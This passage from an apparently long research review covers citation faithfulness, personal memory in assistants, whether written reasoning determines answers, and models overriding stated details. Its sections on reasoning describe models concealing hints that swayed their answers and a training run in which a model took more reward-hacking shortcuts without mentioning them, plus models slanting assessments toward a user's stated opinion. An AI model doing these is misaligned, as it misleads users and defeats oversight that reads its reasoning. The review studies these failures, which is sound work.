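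The rates also don't measure what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful. The first answer about the Joker may have come from the passage about Ledger even though the citation later moved, and a citation that stayed where it was could still be a post-rationalization. To find out whether the answer came from the original passage, one would have to change the actor's name there and see whether the answer changed too.

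Wallat and colleagues ran an earlier version of this test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, and got much higher rates. It cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random. They had no control, but that probably doesn't explain the 57%, since the baseline for an uncited document should be close to zero. The procedure may explain more of it, because Command R+ first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them, which makes post-rationalization more likely.

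Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, transplanted internal states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the components that determine whether it attaches a citation. They concluded that citation relies heavily on shallow cues, such as the same person or thing appearing in both the answer and the passage. This would explain the Ledger result, although that result came from a different model. None of these experiments covers the strongest current models.

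### Rewarding correct answers did not improve citations

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. If learning to find correct answers also taught a model to cite the right source, the agents should follow the planted words less often than the original model. The table shows the difference from the original model in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

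| Agent | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ReSearch | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R-Search | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

Of these differences, only R-Search's 3.0-point drop on RAGTruth is statistically significant. R-Search also did worse on the other datasets, but no agent showed a significant difference in a variant of the test that used passages from unrelated questions.

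This isn't very surprising. The training reward depends on the final answer (and, for R-Search, also on steps in the search), so an agent loses no reward for citing the wrong passage.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. On the two datasets where the original model's rate was around 14%, it would probably have detected a training effect that halved the rate, but it could easily have missed one that cut the rate by a quarter.

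The agents were also trained to run their own searches over several turns, but the test gave them all the same five passages and asked for a single reply. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two sets of citations don't come from quite the same questions. Fixing the passages was reasonable because better searching could otherwise look like better citing, but it leaves open whether the agents cite more faithfully when they choose their own sources.

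### Remembered details that only decorate the answer

An assistant with a memory stores facts about the user or excerpts from past conversations. When the user asks something new, the software adds some of them to the prompt, where they are context like any other text.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on questions given alone, with a user profile, with past conversations, and with both. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health and emotional state. Some questions, such as what a price-to-earnings ratio measures, have the same answer whoever asks. Another model then scored each response for needless personal references, with 100 meaning it had none.

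With a profile, the average score fell from almost 100 to 50.9. The scores were 97.3 for GPT-5.4-mini, 86.3 for GPT-5.4, 26.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Past conversations lowered the average much less, to 95.4. One likely reason is that a separate step first decided whether the question called for any past conversations, while the profile went into the prompt every time.

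Wang and colleagues describe three patterns in the failures:

- **Superficial attribute injection.** A retired police officer asked how GDP differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained it correctly, then compared GDP to the crime statistics of a city.
- **Advice inflation.** An intern with little money asked what the time value of money is. The model defined it, then turned the rest of the response into advice about saving part of an intern's income.
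- **Unsolicited care.** A student asked what a balance sheet shows. After a correct explanation, Claude Haiku 4.5 brought up the student's new baby, money worries and lost sleep, and suggested counseling.

By this report's definition, the models did use these details, since the remark about crime statistics would disappear if the profile didn't mention the police. The test is more informative when applied only to the part of the output that answers the question. The definition of GDP would presumably be the same for a retired nurse, so the police career was mentioned but not used in the answer. Advice inflation is a borderline case, because the response still includes the definition but is mostly about something else.

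Irrelevant details can make an answer less accurate. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on standard tests of arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge.

### Details that change the substance

In other cases the profile changed the advice or the judgment. Wang and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as how to earn some extra income, and listed the options that would be useful to each user. Responses written without a profile included 81.3% of the useful options on average, compared with 43.5% for responses written with one. On the question about extra income, the models were less likely to suggest consulting work to users in poor health, and they steered women towards selling crafts. That breakdown comes from a single question, so it's more an example than a general finding. Responses also score lower on this measure if they discuss a few well-chosen options at length,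 which is often what a person wants from advice.

The profile could also slant an assessment without any visible sign. One user rejected the ideas of the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and asked how influential he was. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a noticeably deflating account and never mentioned the user's opinion. This example alone is weak evidence, since many philosophers would describe Feyerabend that way. But Wang and colleagues also ran the alteration test, reversing the preference in the profile, and the slant reversed in 94.8% of the responses. The experiment seems to cover questions that had already produced slanted responses, so the figure doesn't measure how often slanting occurs in everyday use, but it does show that the stated preference determined the slant.

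The difference between mentioning personal details and using them also appears in attempts to fix the problem. Wang and colleagues had five models consider whether the personal information was necessary before answering. The table shows how this affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores when it had both a profile and past conversations. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | No personal information | With it | With it, after reflection |
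|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding needless references | 99.4 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
| Share of useful options included | 71.3 | 22.1 | 36.3 |
| Resisting the user's opinion | 55.1 | 0.4 | 21.0 |

Reflection removed most of the needless references to personal details but much less of their effect on the substance of responses. This could be worse for users, because without an opening like "Given your background", they may not notice that those details influenced the response.

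### How often models overuse what they remember

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 1,700 questions built around 20 simulated users with long conversation histories. In one question, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Other questions are designed to draw out an irrelevant personal remark, such as one about basketball when a basketball player asks how a friend can recover from a muscle pulled while jogging. The test also covers flattery and repetitive answers. Across the models and memory systems tested, overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without.

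A model without a memory has no remembered details to mention, so its score of nearly 100 on unrelated questions is close to guaranteed. More importantly, the annotators kept a question only if they found a response with memory inappropriate compared with one without, so the test measures how models handle questions that tend to cause trouble, not how often trouble occurs. The comparison between memory systems is more informative. On unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini (now an old model) scored 77.6 with simple retrieval of past text and only 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that organizes what it stores.

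Part of the problem is that the memory systems almost always retrieved something, even when nothing stored was relevant. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave more than twice as much attention to the memories as to the question, after adjusting for length. But attention alone doesn't show that a memory changed the answer.

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each response should ignore a user's stored preference, use it as support or be dominated by it. For example, a preference for music with a strong rhythm doesn't help when the user wants audio to fall asleep to. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. GPT-5 did so 12% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, DeepSeek-V3 38% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the prompt told them to judge whether the preference applied.

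Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results don't really support this, because the smallest model did worst.

Their proposed remedy uses the same Bayesian reasoning as the account of knowledge conflicts in the previous section:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The first factor on the right is the probability that a user with a given intention would phrase the request this way. Someone who wanted loud, rhythmic music would rarely ask for help falling asleep, so that intention is unlikely despite the stored preference. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, this method was correct about 83% of the preferences, compared with 55% for a plain prompt. A simple reminder to check relevance lowered the figure to 24%, so telling a model to be careful can make it less accurate.

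### When an assistant should bring something up

Personalization also has benefits, some of them shown in the same studies. Wang and colleagues asked people to rate how useful the responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. On the factual questions, the average was 3.1 without personal information, 3.4 with a profile and 3.8 with past conversations. People rated the personalized responses as more useful even where the grading model counted the personal references as a fault. On the advice questions, the average fell only from 4.6 to 4.5 with a profile, although the responses left out many more options. These ratings are not conclusive evidence of a benefit, because people also gave slightly higher ratings to assessments that leaned towards the user's opinion (4.1 with a profile, 3.9 without).

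*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Meta's recommendation group, tested newer models on both sides of the problem. Under its scoring rules, a response should draw on a remembered preference when that would help, but it fails if it reveals sensitive information without a clear need, relies on a preference that has expired, or announces the preference with a phrase like "I know you like X". The rules were written for a research test and are not a policy for Meta's products.

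On general questions that called for no personalization, the eight systems scored 75% to 87% for restraint. When the history included a sensitive event such as a divorce or an illness, scores ranged from 38% to 77%. Replacing the full history with a short written memory cut the share of sensitive cases in which Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information from 36.6% to 6.5%, but it slightly reduced GPT-5.5's overall restraint.

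The test also includes cases where the assistant should mention a personal detail without being asked. In one, the user asks about a train to Newark, New Jersey, but their calendar shows a flight from JFK airport in New York. A good assistant would mention the flight. The eight systems scored only 8% to 13% on tasks of this kind, which test whether a system warns the user at the right times.

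## Whether written reasoning determines the answer

The reasoning a model writes before its answer may not affect that answer, and it may leave out something that did. Anyone who reads the reasoning to check an answer or catch misbehavior has to consider both possibilities. Researchers test for the first by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. They test for the second by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

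### Altering one step

Jia and Mu take a question that a model has answered correctly in three or more written steps. They alter one step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue to a new answer. In the original step of one example, a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more, for a total of 8. In the altered step, she buys 7, for a total of 12.

The model can then do one of three things. Writing that she has 8 apples, as though nothing had changed, is a silent bypass. Pointing out that the problem gives 3, not 7, and then getting 8 is a self-correction. Answering 12 is error propagation.

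The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small and now old Google model, on three tests. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and there Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator in a reasoning step. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has harder reasoning tasks, such as keeping track of objects that people swap. For MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the altered step was a false statement in words, such as that the answer is clearly the Golgi apparatus when it is the mitochondria. The table shows the outcomes of 21,238 continuations.

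| Test | Accuracy before any edit | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The experiments always took the model's most likely next token, so continuing from the unaltered steps should reproduce the original correct answer. The baseline for wrong answers is therefore close to zero, and the edits caused nearly all of the wrong answers in the last column. Wrong answers also reused more of the words and numbers from the altered step than right answers did, which suggests that the model built on the error and wasn't just disrupted by the edit.

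Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is decorative on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones.

### Difficulty or the type of edit

The table alone doesn't establish that difficulty is the reason, because GSM8K was both the easiest test and the only one with altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations, with false statements on GSM8K and altered numbers on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. These are the rates of error propagation:

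| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Propagation was higher on the harder problems with both types of edit, by 60.6 percentage points when numbers were edited and 12.1 when words were edited. On the hard problems, propagation differed by 45.9 points between the two types of edit. The matched comparison therefore supports an effect of difficulty, and shows that this effect depends heavily on whether the edit damages the calculation itself.

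Jia and Mu put more weight on difficulty than this. They fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations and attribute 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. But the hardest level contains only numerical edits, so the regression can't separate difficulty from type of edit at that level. The 98.8% is also not a share of all the variation in the outcomes.

The comparison between subjects within MMLU is better controlled, since they all have the same four-option format and the same five types of edit. Altered steps led to a wrong answer 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology, where Gemma answered 93% of questions correctly, and 52.2% of the time in college mathematics, where it answered 36% correctly. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered. When 1 was added to a number, the error propagated in 6.1% of cases on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic,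 about the same as when the number was doubled.

A likely explanation for the arithmetic is that the network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. It can redo 5 + 3 while it writes the next line, but in a long calculation it has to take the earlier result from the text.

The results on knowledge questions may have more to do with the weighing of odds described in the section on knowledge conflicts. When a question is hard, the model's own answer has less support, so a confident false sentence outweighs it more easily. On MMLU, flatly asserting a wrong answer carried the error through to the final answer in 31.0% of cases, compared with only 8.5% for contradicting a factual premise. In an extreme case on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote nothing further 97.7% of the time when the altered step declared that the answer was definitely some wrong number, apparently because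 it treated the declaration as the final answer. Edits that assert an answer test whether a model accepts the assertion more than whether it relies on its reasoning.

Propagation was also more common after early edits (33.5%) than after late ones (22.5%), partly because an early error leaves more steps that can go wrong.

### Which labels depend on the judge

Distinguishing silent bypass from self-correction requires interpreting the reasoning, while checking whether the final answer is wrong does not. In one case, the altered step evaluated "not(True)" as True, and the model then used the correct value without comment. It might have rejected the altered step or just ignored it.

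Jia and Mu sorted the clearer cases with a keyword rule and had another model, Claude Haiku, classify 3,952 ambiguous ones. When Haiku instead classified all 15,336 continuations with correct answers, the share of silent bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four prompts. The rate of error propagation stayed the same, but only because cases of error propagation were not reclassified.

Two people then labelled 500 continuations without knowing the automatic labels. Their labels best matched those from the strictest definition of self-correction, which gave a bypass rate of 89.2%, and they classified many of the supposed self-corrections as bypasses. The 36.3% self-correction rate on MMLU is therefore probably much too high.

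In a random sample of 60 continuations from all three tests, the automatic procedure put propagation on BIG-Bench Hard at 44%, but the two human labelers put it at 24%. The automatic procedure had marked some correct answers wrong when the answer was a word or an option letter. The human labels put propagation at 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K, so the order of the tests is unchanged, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard shrinks to 9 points in a very small sample.

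Jia and Mu also looked for the three outcomes in Gemma's internal states. A simple classifier distinguished bypasses from the other cases with 79.4% accuracy, about 12 points better than always guessing the most common outcome. But pushing the states in the corresponding direction didn't turn one outcome into another. The strongest intervention, which combined eight directions, changed 14 of 57 cases of error propagation and almost no bypasses.

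### What an ignored error shows

A silent bypass shows that the altered step did not decide the answer, but the model may still have relied on the original step before the edit. The question about the apples and any earlier steps remain in the context, so the model can recover the 3 from them and continue, much as a person who spots a wrong subtotal carries on with the right one. As with the museum's opening hours, a second copy of the information can hide the model's reliance on the first.

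Jia and Mu say their procedure prevents the model from working out the answer afresh from the question, as it could if asked for the answer in a new message. The procedure probably makes this less likely, but the model can still attend to the question, and a bypass rate of 94.5% on GSM8K suggests that it often does.

The continuation test shows whether a false step can mislead a model, not whether the model needs its steps. A model could fail without its steps and still resist every planted error, and the test would then classify its reasoning as decorative. Testing whether a model needs its steps requires taking them away, which Lanham and colleagues (2023) did in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by removing steps or making the model answer early. Newer models solve more problems without visible reasoning, as Davies and Bearman (2026) report from developers' own evaluations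 in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

Written reasoning can also be useful to a reader when the bypass rate is high. A program's log file can be an accurate record even though editing it doesn't change what the program does. Jia and Mu write in their summary that on easy tasks the written steps carry "no signal" for someone monitoring the model. Later in the paper, however, they accept that a high bypass rate is compatible with reasoning that reflects the model's computation, and that their test can't settle whether it does.

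Error propagation is easier to interpret, since it shows that text in the position of a reasoning step can determine the answer. This matters when outside material enters the reasoning, such as when a search tool returns a wrong figure halfway through a task. The result is weaker evidence about the steps a model writes for itself. The test also includes only questions the model first answered correctly and alters only one step at a time, so several consistent errors might have a larger effect.

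### The contrast with a reasoning-trained model

Jia and Mu repeated the test on two more models. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means that it learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning. DeepSeek had trained the larger model with reinforcement learning. The rates of error propagation were:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
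|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests and followed the altered steps more often. This fits the idea that a model is more likely to follow altered steps when the task is harder for that model. The DeepSeek model rarely followed the altered steps, and Jia and Mu suggest that its training made it check its work.

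A simpler explanation is that the model may have copied from its thinking. It first writes a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter solution in numbered steps, and Jia and Mu altered only the solution. If the thinking stayed in the context, as it normally would, the model still had a complete and correct derivation. The low rates would then be weak evidence about checking, and no evidence about whether the thinking determines the answer.

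The model also scored only 38.5% on GSM8K, against about 85% in public results, perhaps because the experiment's way of choosing tokens doesn't suit it. The comparison is between models from different developers, so it can't isolate the effect of the training. Jia and Mu tried to compare Gemma before and after post-training, but the base model hardly ever wrote its reasoning in three or more steps. A later section discusses whether training can teach a model to recover from errors.

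### Planting a hint

The second kind of experiment uses an influence that the experimenters already know about. They ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint that favors one option. If the model's answer changes to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. (The "less than 20%" in the first section comes from Jia and Mu's summary of this study and is lower than either model's rate.) Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so greater length doesn't indicate that a model has disclosed the hint.

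Both models are from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 20% to 45% of each model's answers, 10,276 in total.

Young assessed the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgment of the hint, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The table gives the acknowledgment rates for the five hints that added text to the prompt.

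| What the hint claims | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

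The sixth hint consisted of moving the wrong option to first place. It changed only 186 answers, too few to say much about.

By Claude's judgment, models least often acknowledged pressure to agree with a professor or with their own supposed earlier answer, and most often acknowledged hints about the grader or a stolen answer key. The results didn't follow the pattern Young had expected, in which models would acknowledge subtle hints less often than blatant ones.

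The professor's row shows why mentioning an opinion needs to be distinguished from using it. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half the cases Claude found that the reasoning didn't rest on the professor's opinion, presumably because the model went on to give other grounds for the answer. A reader who searched the reasoning for the word "professor" would find it but could still misunderstand what decided the answer.

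The first method gives an overall acknowledgment rate of 69.7%, and the second gives 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rates are 68.3% and 98.9%. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how acknowledgment was defined.

### Why the rates differ between studies and models

Claude judged that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. But Young's hints were more explicit, which makes them easier to mention, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. The company serving the model may also have updated it between the two experiments. The higher rate therefore isn't evidence that reasoning has become more honest.

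The share of hints that the 12 models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of this variation. QwQ-32B acknowledged 56.3% of the hints and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think 81.0%, although both have 32 billion parameters. Young concludes that training matters more than size, which may well be right, but these two models also differ in their data.

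In some of the unacknowledged cases, the hint may also have had no influence. Young compared each answer with a single answer given without the hint. If a model gave several options similar probabilities, any added sentence might have changed its answer, and about a third of random switches to a wrong answer would match the hint. A control with a neutral sentence of the same length would show how often this happens.

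All of Young's hints were misleading, and models may treat helpful ones differently. According to Young, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones in an experiment on 445 logic puzzles. The model may mention false hints more often because they conflict with its own work.

### What reaches the final answer

Many users see only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the thinking and the answer separately for words related to the hint. The search covered 10,506 cases from the same data in which the model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

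| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Mentions of the hint appeared in the thinking in about 88% of cases and in the answer in about 33%. Hints attributed to a professor were mentioned in both places most often, in 58.8% of cases. The hint was mentioned only in the thinking in 72.2% of cases when it was a supposed earlier answer, and in 62.7% when it was a stolen answer key.

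Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint in their thinking but not in their answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did this in 93.0% of cases and mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B did it in 19.6% of cases.

Such gaps need not mean that models are suppressing what they know, which is how Young describes them in the earlier paper. An answer is usually much shorter than the thinking, and a one-line reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out nearly everything. The thinking often runs to thousands of tokens, so a word like "source" or "evaluation" has many chances to appear for unrelated reasons. The search also misses paraphrases. It would be fairer to ask each model to list the reasons for its answer, then check whether it still leaves out the hint.

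Whatever caused the omission, someone monitoring a model by reading only its answers would miss most of these hints. Developers often keep the full reasoning private because, according to Davies and Bearman, competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out.

Even full access to a model's thinking has limits, because the model may write it after deciding on an answer. Young cites experiments by Boppana and colleagues, who used classifiers on models' internal states and found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning. A hint could affect the answer before the first relevant sentence appears.

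### A penalty on written reasoning

Young suggests that the gap between a model's thinking and its answer is a by-product of training rather than deliberate deception. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does nothing to keep the reasoning complete. This remains a hypothesis because the study includes no checkpoints from before and after training. Young also reports more direct evidence from Chen and colleagues, who found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

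Applying a reward to a model's written reasoning can also do harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means collecting the reward without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

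*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of LessWrong posts, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

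The 61% refers to words, and the number of shortcuts that the model admitted to probably fell much less. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose by 26% along with the typical features:

- At the start, it mentioned 89 shortcuts and took 11 silently.
- At the end, it mentioned 80 and took 46 silently.

On this assumption, the shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by only about 10%, while those it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone tracking the words used in the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, though, so the reasoning hadn't become useless.

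This was a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model, and its results may not carry over to the largest models. But it compares the same model at different points in training, and it has a control. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model in the first run stopped mentioning them.

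## How training favours typical cases over the details given

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is named Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is the day after Sunday. A model that still brings up the horse is answering the riddle it learned instead of the question it was given. Unlike in a knowledge conflict, no fact is in dispute, but the model has learned the kind of answer that such questions usually need.

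### Riddles with the trick removed

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and made a second version of each, changing a few words so that the trick no longer applied. The two versions of the cowboy riddle are one of these pairs. Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each with thinking mode off, giving a one-sentence explanation with each answer. The researchers also gave 100 adults six questions each to answer on paper.

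The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the real ones. In 90.8% of the cases where models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick.

The lenient scoring accepted any answer that resolved the question logically. For the Monday version, that included saying that the horse's name is Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday. A model could therefore earn the point without noticing that the question no longer contained a trick.

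The last column of this table shows how many of the real riddles each model could recite.

| Model | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
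| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

(A statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of each riddle puts the fall for Claude Opus 4.6 at 98.8% to 30.1%.)

Fascendini and colleagues measured recitation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. When a model remembered a riddle one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 24% lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered ones right, so memorizing a riddle doesn't force a model to give the original answer to an altered version.

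The results for people and models on the real riddles are only partly comparable. The experimenters discarded responses from participants who already knew the riddle, but the models had already learned many of the riddles and could answer some from memory.

The altered questions are also odd to ask, because "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining. Almost every text worded like a riddle is one, so the wording raises the odds of a trick, in the sense used in the section on knowledge conflicts. Fascendini and colleagues consider this objection and reply that, whatever one calls the inference, the models don't evaluate the content to see whether a trick is needed. That is slightly overstated. The models used trick reasoning in 82.7% of responses to the real riddles and 49.7% of responses to the altered ones, so the changed words did have an effect. The effect was much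 smaller than it was on people, who got the same wording and looked for a trick in only 11.6% of their responses to the altered versions.

### Does thinking help?

Two studies from 2025 seem to have opposite results. *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved nearly all the originals. On the altered versions, OpenAI's thinking model o3 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o, which doesn't have a thinking mode, scored 29.5%. o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o didn't, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 didn't.

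However, thinking is not the only difference between o3 and GPT-4o. Some of the altered puzzles also contain a new trick. In one, a man calls his dog across a river on a hot, rainy day, and the dog arrives without getting any fur wet. The classic solution is that the river is frozen, but here the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. A model may miss this without falling back on the solution it remembers.

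Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made better-matched comparisons by running four models with thinking both on and off. Their test has 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems, 34 of them from the AIME, an American school competition. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Puzzles, thinking off | Puzzles, thinking on | AIME, thinking off | AIME, thinking on |
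|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

None of the four models did better with thinking on, and the two Qwen models did far worse. In one puzzle, the first pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the correct answer is that the number of rabbits never changes. One model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and worked out the Fibonacci numbers, which solve the famous version of the problem. In another case, a model was told that the question was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs) and treated that statement as a typo.

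These models often overrode a condition that their reasoning had reflected. Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning reflected the conditions of the problem. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B passed this check in 96% of attempts with thinking mode on and 84% with it off. But among the attempts that passed, it reached the right answer only 38% of the time with thinking mode on, compared with 74% with it off.

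Cutting the thinking short is a poor remedy. A limit of 2,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its score on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. Telling the model that the question contained no typos worked better. The best of three such prompts raised the score on the altered problems to 42.7% without lowering it on the originals. With 34 problems, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

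Thinking therefore made matters worse in some models of early 2025, but the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that it needn't.

### Walking to the car wash

The same thing happens with everyday questions. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Most assistants said to walk, as people normally would for that distance, although the car has to be there to be washed.

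Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions of this type for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. In each question, the plan can't work, but the numbers given invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, while GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time. The researchers kept questions that a strong model got wrong and rewrote the ones it got right, so these scores don't measure how often models make this mistake in everyday use. GLM-5.1, also among the 12, identified the problem but went along with the plan anyway on 44.0% of the questions. Models that did this often answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts without the surrounding task.

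A high score on trap questions can also mislead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may answer "drive" only because driving is the safe answer to questions of this kind. To tell the difference, one has to remove the hidden constraint and see whether the answer changes. They wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ in a single fact, such as whether the user has to move a couch or a lamp, and calculated:

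selectivity = p(cautious choice | constraint applies) − p(cautious choice | constraint removed)

This applies the subtraction from the first section to a detail that the prompt implies but doesn't state. A model that always makes the cautious choice scores 0, no matter how many trap questions it gets right.

| | Cautious choice when the constraint applies | Cautious choice when it doesn't | Selectivity |
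|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models in the study were less selective than people, although the comparison somewhat favours people because the researchers kept only the pairs on which people agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but when a constraint was absent, it still acted on it 18% of the time, much as it looked for tricks in the altered riddles. One prompt seemed to fix the problem, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a separate set of trap questions, but it didn't make the model more selective on the pairs.

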